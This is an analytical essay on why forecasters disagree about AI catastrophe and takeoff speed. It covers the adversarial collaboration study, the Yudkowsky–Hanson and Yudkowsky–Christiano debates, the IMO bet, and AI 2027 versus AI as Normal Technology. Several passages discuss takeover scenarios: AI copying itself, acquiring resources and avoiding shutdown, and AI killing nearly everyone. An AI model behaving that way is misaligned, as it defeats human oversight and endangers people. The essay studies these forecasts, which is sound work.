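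The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising and about an hour each on four.

The two groups' forecasts barely converged. The median sceptic started at 0.10 percent and ended at 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant went from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the public and political reaction to AI that spring as their reason, not the sceptics' arguments. The study later appeared in *Risk Analysis*, in an issue that Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* dates to 2025.

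The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 percent chance and the median sceptic 1 percent. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. For 49 of these pairs, one of two versions of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question.

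Even so, it would not reduce it by much. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR does | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

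Blake and Yael are 22.7 points apart, a gap that will grow to about 30 points if METR reports these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it doesn't. The researchers calculate that learning the result should reduce the disagreement by 5.35 percent, or about one percentage point. Any convergence would come mostly from Yael becoming less worried if METR doesn't find the abilities.

But this depends on the compromise between their probabilities. If Yael is right that METR has a 31.5 percent chance of reporting these abilities, the average difference afterwards will still be 22.7 points. If Blake is right that the chance is 15 percent, it will be about 20.9. So Yael has no reason to expect the question to bring them closer on average. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that people who disagree a lot probably won't find one question that would settle much of their disagreement,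 because if one existed, they would already disagree less.

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. The sceptics trusted other superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted well-known alignment researchers. The question about alignment researchers would probably widen the disagreement. If three of five named researchers halved their estimates of the risk, Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30 to 15 percent. If they didn't, Riley would go to 33.8 percent. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001 percent either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so they should expect to disagree by about 10 percent more once the question resolves.

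### Did they misunderstand each other?

After the project, the researchers asked participants for the best arguments on both sides. Each group's summary of the other's case mostly matched what the other group had said. For example, both groups reported the sceptics' arguments that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and that killing everyone is very hard. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without fully understanding it. But misunderstanding probably doesn't explain most of the difference between 0.12 and 20 percent.

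The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics. Because the groups still disagreed greatly under this less extreme definition of "catastrophe", a dispute about the word doesn't explain their disagreement either.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much less about longer periods. The researchers asked for the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median was 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. A sceptic and a concerned participant could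 therefore agree that AI might well ruin the world while having dates centuries apart in mind.

The sceptics and the concerned group seem to have disagreed because they trusted different arguments, and asking for a definition would not have settled that. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes and to doubt long theoretical arguments. The concerned group tended to think that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

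Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed said their collaborations had changed someone's beliefs, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### From risk to takeoff

Several of the study's questions were also about takeoff. The table shows how far the concerned group should have expected to outscore the sceptics, based on the two groups' median forecasts.

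| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 | 65% | 70% | 0.006 |
| US growth averages at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 0.09 |
| The computing power needed for top performance on a leading AI test falls a hundredfold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | 0.18 |
| METR or a similar group reports that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, by the end of 2030 | 25% | 1% | 0.60 |
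| World output rises more than 15 percent above its previous peak in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 1.01 |

The largest gap is on the last question, the only one here that extends beyond 2030. Every sceptic gave a probability of 11.2 percent or less, and every concerned participant gave 15 percent or more. Both groups had the same written definition of that growth, so this is good evidence of a substantive disagreement about takeoff, much like the one between Nora and Felix.

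The METR question is an exception to the pattern of late gaps, because the groups disagreed considerably about something they would know by 2030. But they would learn little from the answer about catastrophe by 2100. Observers can therefore learn which side predicts AI better long before they learn which side is right about the risk.

The rankings of the cruxes do not carry over to takeoff, because they depend on the main question. The median participant in each group thought US growth by 2030 would be uninformative about the risk of catastrophe. But it might be very informative about whether world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which is Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. To find out, somebody would have to ask for conditional forecasts on that question.

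The participants disagreed about how explosive growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought that growth above 15 percent would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that such AI existed. This is a reason to keep forecasts of takeoff separate from forecasts of harm.

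The two groups also seem to disagree about what happens after human-level AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100, counting only mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

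Many sceptics therefore appear to expect a takeoff lasting centuries. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. Some of the 405-year difference may still be about definitions, because it's hard to say exactly when AI has become "the primary force". Some sceptics thought that humans and AI might gradually merge, which doesn't fit the question well. The Forecasting Research Institute says it would like to understand the sceptics' long delay better.

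### Checking the earlier tournament

The sceptics had all taken part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. Participants could earn rewards for persuading others, but the two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The groups often agreed about AI in the near term.

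Some of their near-term forecasts have since proved wrong. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, an outcome Yudkowsky and Christiano had also bet on. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 percent chance. A forecaster who had given it 23 percent would have gained a likelihood ratio of ten over them from this one event.

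Longterm Wiki also describes the experts as about 2.5 times as accurate as the superforecasters on AI benchmarks. The experts were more worried about extinction, but they may have done better simply because they knew more about AI. To find out whether more worried forecasters are more accurate, one would have to compare forecasters within each group.

Even if the link were strong, someone could be right about how quickly AI will learn mathematics and wrong about whether it will endanger anyone. The inference is more direct for takeoff, because an unexpectedly early gold medal in mathematics is evidence that AI is improving faster than the superforecasters thought. But it is weak evidence of how long factories and hospitals will take to change.

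### Weak numbers

Twenty-two people are too few to rank 37 cruxes reliably, and Rosenberg and colleagues say many of their cruxes are not clearly better than others. They also chose the participants for their disagreement, so the study can show what such people disagree about but not how common their views are.

People's forecasts can also change a lot when they think for longer. The researchers asked twice how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The median answer among concerned participants was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after about an hour. With more thought, they went from seeing the disasters as a reason for more worry to seeing them as a reason for less.

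If the rules for deciding whether an event has happened (the resolution criteria) are vague, the dispute can become one about words again. One sceptic pointed out that METR might report the three abilities in a very weak form. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the others. If Nora counts a weak demonstration and Felix doesn't, their percentages may differ even though they expect the same thing to happen. They can guard against this by agreeing how to judge a few borderline cases before forecasting.

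But a precise question may not test the main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to peripheral tests. AI researchers are also tempted to choose peripheral tests, because it is much easier to check a test score than whether AI can run a laboratory.

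A single percentage can also hide how little someone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, counting only the side known to have one, or at 4/6, counting every side that might. Two people who know almost nothing about 2040 may likewise give very different percentages, and the formula will then give a large gap between them. It helps to also ask each person for a range and what evidence would narrow it.

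### Why bets can mislead

Betting gives people a reason to be honest, but it works badly for events that are many years away. Suppose that in 2026 someone thinks an event in 2040 has a 55 percent chance and can bet $100 on it at even odds. Her expected profit is $10. If she instead put the $100 in an account that paid 5 percent a year, she would make about $98 by 2040, so she may refuse the bet even though she believes what she says. The two sides can reduce this problem by investing the stakes until the bet is settled.

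Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, so the person who expects humanity to survive can pay first. Suppose Felix gives Oscar $100 now, and Oscar promises to repay a larger sum in 2040 if humanity survives. With interest at 5 percent, Felix needs at least $198 to break even. If Oscar thinks there is a 50 percent chance that nobody will be left to repay, he should be willing to promise up to $396. But Felix has to trust Oscar for fourteen years, and Oscar might instead borrow the $100 from a bank and repay only $198.

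A takeoff that harms nobody can distort a bet too. Suppose Nora thinks everyone will be so rich after output doubles in a year that an extra dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to her as it would be otherwise. A contract pays her $1 in 2040 if output has doubled. She believes this has a 60 percent chance, but the most she should stake on it is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.13

or 13 cents. Someone who took that price as her probability would think she was eight points away from Felix, when the real difference is 55. An unpaid forecast doesn't have this problem, though Nora then has only her reputation to lose if she exaggerates.

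## What did Yudkowsky disagree about with Hanson and Christiano?

Yudkowsky had been arguing about takeoff for thirteen years, at first mainly with Hanson, when he and Christiano made the best-known bet on the subject. They had spent about two months looking for something they disagreed about and would see soon. They settled on a mathematics competition for school students, and bet no money. All three men wrote at length about what they expected and why, so their predictions can be compared without using the disputed terms.

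### Hanson: can one team outgrow everyone else?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", in which a single project's AI would go from having little effect on the world to being far more capable than everyone else put together. He claimed this would take weeks or hours, and that the project's team might be quite small.

Hanson also expected rapid growth, but spread across many firms and countries. He based this on the history of farming and industry, which each sped up growth enormously without any single village or factory outgrowing the rest of the world. The people who started each change gained from it, but others copied them and traded with them. Hanson expected that AI projects would likewise buy much of what they needed from one another and that their ideas would leak.

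Hanson thought it very unlikely that an AI project would go, within a year, from being one competitor among many to producing more than the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought that something like this would probably happen. They would have disagreed about this however they defined "fast".

### A few insights, or a great deal of knowledge?

Yudkowsky and Hanson made different predictions partly because they disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into how to think could account for most of an AI's ability. Hanson thought that ability comes mainly from a huge store of knowledge and specialized skills, which people build up piece by piece. If Hanson was right, no single team could own most of that store, and an AI that tried to improve itself would have to find the pieces one at a time.

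Hanson admired the Cyc project because its staff took seriously how much there is to know. They had been writing common-sense facts into a database by hand since 1984. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees and humans share most of their genes, and that natural selection had little time to add new ones, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. Evolution had selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small change to a brain can make many new abilities possible at once.

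Cyc never became generally capable. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within days it was stronger than the program that had beaten one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky said this supported his side. Hanson replied that success at a single game with simple, fully specified rules is weak evidence of how much an AI needs to know to run a business.

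GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is harder to count as evidence for either side. One fairly simple network learned to translate, answer questions and write some code, which is evidence against the idea that each skill needs its own tool. But it learned these things from an enormous quantity of human writing, which looks like the accumulated knowledge Hanson had emphasised. This part of the dispute is verbal, because both men could agree about how OpenAI trained GPT-3 and still argue about whether its ability came from "content". GPT-3 counts against Hanson if content means knowledge that people have to enter by hand, but it is at least partly evidence for him if content includes whatever a network learns from text.

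In 2021 Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 (a DeepMind program for predicting protein shapes) had refuted Hanson's expectations of gradual progress and specialised systems. He added that events from 2015 to 2020 had differed from Hanson's view even more than his own view did, and he counted that as his mistake.

Hanson has done better on the first question so far. No project has outgrown the others, and in February 2026 *AGI is Here* named models from two rival companies as equally deserving of the term. The leading teams are not small either. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that he would not be shocked if AGI came from a gigantic project. But Yudkowsky's main claim is about what will happen once an AI passes some threshold. The fact that this hasn't happened yet doesn't refute the claim, though each year without it should make someone who holds the claim a little less confident about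 when it will happen.

### Christiano: what happens to the economy first?

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote objections to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* as he read it. He and Christiano then argued about it in a series of online chats, which Cotra and a few others joined, and published the transcripts later that year.

They began by clearing up a misunderstanding, which made the disagreement larger. The essay had described fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no year of 3,000 percent growth. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5 percent until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

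Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky was confident that it would not, mainly because he thought the economy fails to adopt most improvements. He said that researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting approval to sell it takes years. Self-driving cars that can handle 99 percent of situations are worth almost nothing, he argued, because nobody is allowed to build a city around them. He expected AI that was merely very useful to meet the same obstacles.

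Christiano answered that growth would start with factories, robots, solar panels, computer chips and data centres, not with houses or medicine, which everyone agrees are slow. He expected at least some countries to allow it. He guessed that AI hardware and software would make up 10 to 20 percent of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement.

Yudkowsky then conceded that a boom limited to computing hardware would feel much more like part of his own story. If making hardware were 2.5 percent of world output and quadrupled, total output would rise by only about 10 percent. So two people could expect the same boom in chip factories and still disagree about the four-year doubling, if one of them thought the rest of the economy would not grow. Yudkowsky suspected that a more important disagreement lay behind the talk about GDP, and said that caring about GDP felt alien to him.

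### How much warning does a worse version give?

Christiano argued that before anyone builds a powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a worse version, but argued that it might have 95 percent of the technology and almost none of the effect. He noted that there was an almost-critical pile of uranium in Chicago before the first critical one, but only an hour before. The Wright brothers also built earlier machines, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent more slowly.

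Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had almost no effect either. Engineers had to improve it for years before it mattered to the travel industry, and by then many people were working on aeroplanes. He thought AI had already passed the stage equivalent to the first aeroplane flight.

With Cotra's help, they put the question in numbers by asking how long a given AI would take to improve itself, without human help, until it was far beyond human level. They agreed that an AI that would need two years must come before one that would need two hours, but disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. If it does, the slower AI will finish first and takeoff will last about two years; otherwise, the faster AI can overtake it.

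Christiano thought this time probably falls smoothly and guessed that it halves every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so on his guess the slower AI would have an eleven-year margin. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky thinks the time is infinite for every AI below some threshold and then drops straight to a short time. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

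The method of elimination works well here, because the question contains neither "fast" nor "takeoff" and its answer would settle much of the original dispute. But nobody knows how to measure the time. If Yudkowsky is right, the result of every test before the threshold will be "never". Christiano thinks that today's systems would be so slow that nobody would bother to try.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

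Yudkowsky often cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He said that people who expect smooth progress are regularly "caught flat-footed" by events like this. Christiano denied that AlphaGo counted against his view, and the two of them looked at the record.

From 1980 to 2015, Christiano reported, go programs had gained about one "stone" of strength a year, a stone being the unit in which players measure a handicap. He first estimated that DeepMind's programs had put go five or six years ahead of that trend. Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have picked this unit afterwards to make the jump look small, and asked about Elo points, which measure strength by wins and losses. Christiano pointed out that his graph of the trend dated from 2014. But when he did the sum in Elo, the result was larger:

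- The old rate was about 200 points a year.
- AlphaGo's strongest successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which would have taken 16 years at that rate.
- It had taken DeepMind about five years, so the program was 11 years ahead of schedule.

After allowing for faster hardware and some exaggeration in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years, which he accepted was much more than his first figure.

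So they could roughly agree about how big the jump was, but they still disagreed about what it meant for AGI. Christiano said that very few people had worked seriously on go, so a large laboratory could leap past them. He said companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology that leads to AGI, and that nobody leaps past an industry of that size. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a crowded field. The world spent far more on travel than the Wright brothers did, but hardly any of it on flying machines. Christiano said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if AI research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

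AlphaGo's win over Lee is weak evidence about which of them forecasts better. Superforecasters had given it a 20 percent chance, and Yudkowsky said he had not disagreed with them at the time. If two people would have given an event the same probability, its happening doesn't favor either of them as a forecaster, however surprising it was.

### Talking past each other

Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his view depended on what had changed between chimpanzees and humans. He answered with arguments about elephants and dinosaurs. Elephants' brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, so if size were enough, elephants should have become intelligent easily. Christiano and Cotra found this hard to follow, because they wanted to know whether humans differed from chimpanzees in anything besides brain size.

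It took dozens of messages to discover that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the question, which he thought was why apes rather than elephants gave rise to an intelligent species. He then said that his view did not require a major new mechanism in the human line after it split from the chimpanzees. Christiano readily accepted major changes before that split. They tried to estimate how many changes had happened in each period, but in the end Yudkowsky could not say which estimates would favour whose view.

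They had a similar problem with the word "innovation". Christiano thought that larger versions of existing systems, with regular small improvements, could lead to AGI. Yudkowsky expected AGI to need at least one more big insight. Christiano therefore listed some possible changes to the design of language models, and Yudkowsky sorted them into big and small. Christiano observed that, by Yudkowsky's standard, researchers were already making more than one big change a year. A forecast of "big innovations" would therefore come true on both views.

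Christiano proposed dropping the word and asking how much computing power a new idea saves. He said he would be very surprised to see, within a few years, a single clever idea worth four times the computing power. If DeepMind beat Google's other researchers by a factor of ten on machine translation in the following year, that would count significantly against his view. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size.

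They checked this against the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Christiano read the original paper as showing a saving of about 100-fold for translating English into German and about 10-fold for French. He said this surprised him and was evidence against his view, though he expected such gains to keep shrinking as more people joined the field.

They really disagree about how often a small group will find something that gives a tenfold saving in a field where many others are already trying. Answering that would test their views better than most of the questions they discussed, because it bears on whether one project could get far ahead. It is also expensive to check, and companies rarely spend millions of dollars running last year's method at this year's scale just to measure how much worse it does.

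### Why did Yudkowsky make so few predictions?

Christiano offered to bet on benchmark scores, wages, the size of industries, the price of computing, or another quantity of Yudkowsky's choice. Yudkowsky turned down most of these offers.

Yudkowsky was confident about what happens once an AI is well past human level. He compared the period before that to a rocket's climb through the atmosphere, where turbulence makes the path hard to predict. He expected some trends to break sharply upwards, but said he could not have predicted that Go would be one of them. When a benchmark already had two years of data, he expected the trend to continue, if only because people work to improve whatever they measure. He and Christiano each thought the present world fitted their own view, so on any particular question both would start from the same trend line.

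| Question they considered | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|
| Will the world economy grow by more than 10 percent a year for four years in a row before 2045? Christiano offered 25 percent. | Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the end of the world was visibly close |
| Will a computer prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before world growth reaches 7 percent a year? Christiano said one in three. | Yudkowsky was confident that growth would stay low, not that anyone would get round to the proof |
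| Will anyone spend $10 trillion on training one model? | It would strongly favour Christiano's view, but his view set no date by which it had to happen |
| Will income from Codex, OpenAI's code-writing program, grow smoothly? Christiano expected it to. | Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by stagnation or by a huge leap |

Christiano found this exasperating. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprised people who thought like Christiano, which is a claim about whose forecasts are better. Christiano thought Yudkowsky should therefore be able to name a future event that his way of thinking would forecast better. Christiano did not mind if the two views led to the same predictions about everything before the end of the world, but then neither side could claim a better record.

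Yudkowsky answered that he did not think he knew much about the years before the end, and that claiming to know anything about the future was daring enough. He thought Christiano should be the one to make narrow predictions, because Christiano had the narrow theory, in which investors see profitable technologies coming and progress stays orderly. He later backed off a little, saying that when he tried to reason in Christiano's way, he couldn't see why it predicted one thing and not another.

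Christiano was right that Yudkowsky could claim little credit from past events. A theory earns credit only from events to which it gave a higher probability than its rival did, and Yudkowsky had mostly declined to give probabilities. But he did make a testable prediction, that there will be no four-year doubling of world output before the world ends.

In 2021 Christiano predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose ground to other companies that profit from AI, and suggested the chip manufacturer TSMC for comparison. Over the next four years Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. Yudkowsky had said at the time that he had no competing forecast, so the result is some evidence about Christiano's judgement of Nvidia but almost none about which of them is right about takeoff.

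Cotra suggested the most promising solution. They could choose a set of benchmarks and bet on *how many* would break above their trends in two or three years. Yudkowsky could then predict surprises without saying where they would occur. He liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the best school mathematicians in each country. Contestants get six problems over two days, and roughly the top twelfth win gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano finally gave different numbers when they discussed the contest in November 2021. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

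Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Christiano pointed out that a higher number would earn Yudkowsky more credit if an AI did win gold, and later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent.

Christiano and Yudkowsky worded the deadline differently. Christiano's version required an AI built before an Olympiad to win gold at it, so the last chance was July 2025. Yudkowsky's required the technical capability to exist by the end of 2025. An AI finished in October 2025 that could have won gold in July would have counted only under Yudkowsky's version. A difference in meaning could therefore account for part of the gap between 8 and 16 percent, though probably a small part. If Christiano's 8 percent was spread evenly over the 41 months from February 2022 to July 2025, another five months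 would have added about one percentage point.

Yudkowsky noticed one such problem after first giving his forecast for the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI. Its rules required developers to publish their system's code before the Olympiad began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his forecast was about the capability.

Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the *hardest* problem at one of these Olympiads, and he wrote a rule for identifying it. It would usually be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants had fully solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the systems had not solved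 it. Without a written rule, the two sides could have argued at length about what "hardest" meant.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Neither AI solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule. The companies hadn't published their systems' code, so Yudkowsky's early objection to requiring published code turned out to be useful. The difference in deadlines didn't matter, because the results came in time for both.

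One reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought the announcement met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. A public prediction market on the question rose to 93 percent, and a later commenter reported that it resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

### What is the result worth?

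Yudkowsky gave a 16 percent probability to an AI winning gold, and Christiano gave 8 percent. An AI did win gold, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky about 67 percent, and someone who had given him 10 percent should now give him 18 percent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and someone who started at even odds would have moved to only 52 percent for him.

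A factor of two is weak evidence, since Yudkowsky would need four wins like this in a row to exceed ten to one. He thought he would probably lose, so he could have expected to need nearly seventy independent bets like this one to build up that much evidence.

Winning the bet may not justify giving Yudkowsky even twice as much weight as Christiano. In the first version of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that people who had trusted them equally should do so if Yudkowsky won. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. The factor of two compares two forecasts that each took a few hours at most, and it applies to their theories of takeoff only if the theories produced the forecasts.

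There is some reason to doubt that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts came from their views about takeoff. Another reader of the post gave 30 percent, based only on an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. That forecast beats Yudkowsky's by a ratio of 1.9 and Christiano's by 3.75. A former medallist who had helped run a similar competition explained that software could already handle much of the geometry, and that in a lucky year an AI might need only a few more easy problems. Anyone could accept that argument, whatever their view of takeoff. Christiano also did much better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

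### Did the bet test their views about takeoff?

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote in advance that an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent.

If he gave gold an 8 percent chance overall, and a gold would raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, he must have thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for hard takeoff (about 13 percent) as in one that wasn't (about 6 percent). He saw a gold as evidence for hard takeoff because it would suggest that progress depends more on where engineers choose to put their effort than on a steady increase in the size of models.

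But he listed just as many reasons why the bet tested very little. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so the bet could not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving mattered little to the economy, so the bet did not test whether investors would invest heavily in AI before AGI. These are the main points where his view of takeoff differs from Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many other questions did bear on these points, but he and Yudkowsky had not found one on which they disagreed.

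How the medals were won also weakens his reason for updating. OpenAI said that it had used general methods for training a model to reason, and had not built a special system for mathematics. That sounds more like steady improvement of general models than a special engineering effort. The DeepMind systems that solved problem 6 in 2024 had also scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, although they took up to three days on some problems. So a slightly worse version came a year before the winning one, as one would expect from Christiano's argument about precursors. He got no credit for this in the bet, which was only about whether an AI would win gold by a certain date.

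By Chalmers's standard, the Olympiad question was at best a small part of the dispute about takeoff. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff would have fallen only from 30 to about 28 percent, by his figures, and nothing Yudkowsky said suggests that he would have given up his view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had come close to a more relevant question in September 2021. Yudkowsky predicted that the time between AI barely managing a skill and surpassing every human at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano immediately offered to estimate how long AI would need to get from the level of a median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist. He expected it to take years, not decades. Yudkowsky worried that they would both just extend the same trend, and he never gave a number.

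## Why do AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree about the next few years?

In July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology camps spent two days looking for something they strongly disagreed about and would see soon, and they found nothing. In an earlier debate about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano needed about two months to find one bet. Yet the AI 2027 camp expects AI to match the best humans at virtually everything in the early 2030s, while the AI as Normal Technology camp expects people to be better than AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

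### Two publications from April 2025

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about how AI might develop, with numerical forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten. Lifland retells the plot in Filan's interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI gets steadily better at coding until early 2027, when a leading company has nearly automated coding. AI then speeds up research into better AI, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing China, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, builds AI that does what people want.

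The title misled many readers. The authors thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for such a takeoff, but none of them was confident it would happen then. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that newspapers compared the year in the story with the authors' later medians, which exaggerated how much the authors had changed their minds.

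*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, happened to come out two weeks after *AI 2027*. In a later guide on their newsletter of the same name, they compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, explaining that "normal" doesn't mean trivial or predictable. Their main claim is that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, not when a laboratory develops it. Getting from development to deployment is slow because companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

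Kokotajlo's earlier record supports part of this. In 2021 he wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as almost entirely right. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its predictions about technology were eerily accurate. But they say its predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that Kokotajlo conceded this when he debated one of them.

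### The workshop and the joint essay

Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended the July workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which both teams revised until they accepted it. In the essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, they say they were surprised to find no strongly held disagreement about the near term.

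AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology began by agreeing on what "strong AGI" means: AI systems that can learn, adapt, handle new situations, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do almost everything people can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply.

Both teams say that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another. When it takes over part of AI research, the parts it hasn't taken over will limit how fast the research as a whole can go. Both teams also say that strong AGI would not be normal if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade, because it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

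These two agreements commit the teams to less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed only about what would follow from strong AGI, which they don't expect any time soon. They say that its arrival within a decade would mean their view had failed. The AI 2027 team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat *before* strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans at most jobs long before it matches them at all jobs.

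The teams then made some shared predictions:

- By 2027 or 2028, it is possible that AI will outscore the best human experts on every ability test in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. It might do the same on ARC-AGI-3.
- At the end of 2029, none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to "independently discover new science".

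### What "probably" and "possible" leave open

Two people can both say that something probably won't happen even if one gives it a 40 percent chance and the other 1 percent. The AI 2027 team says it agrees "only barely" that strong AGI won't come before 2029. In early 2026, Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

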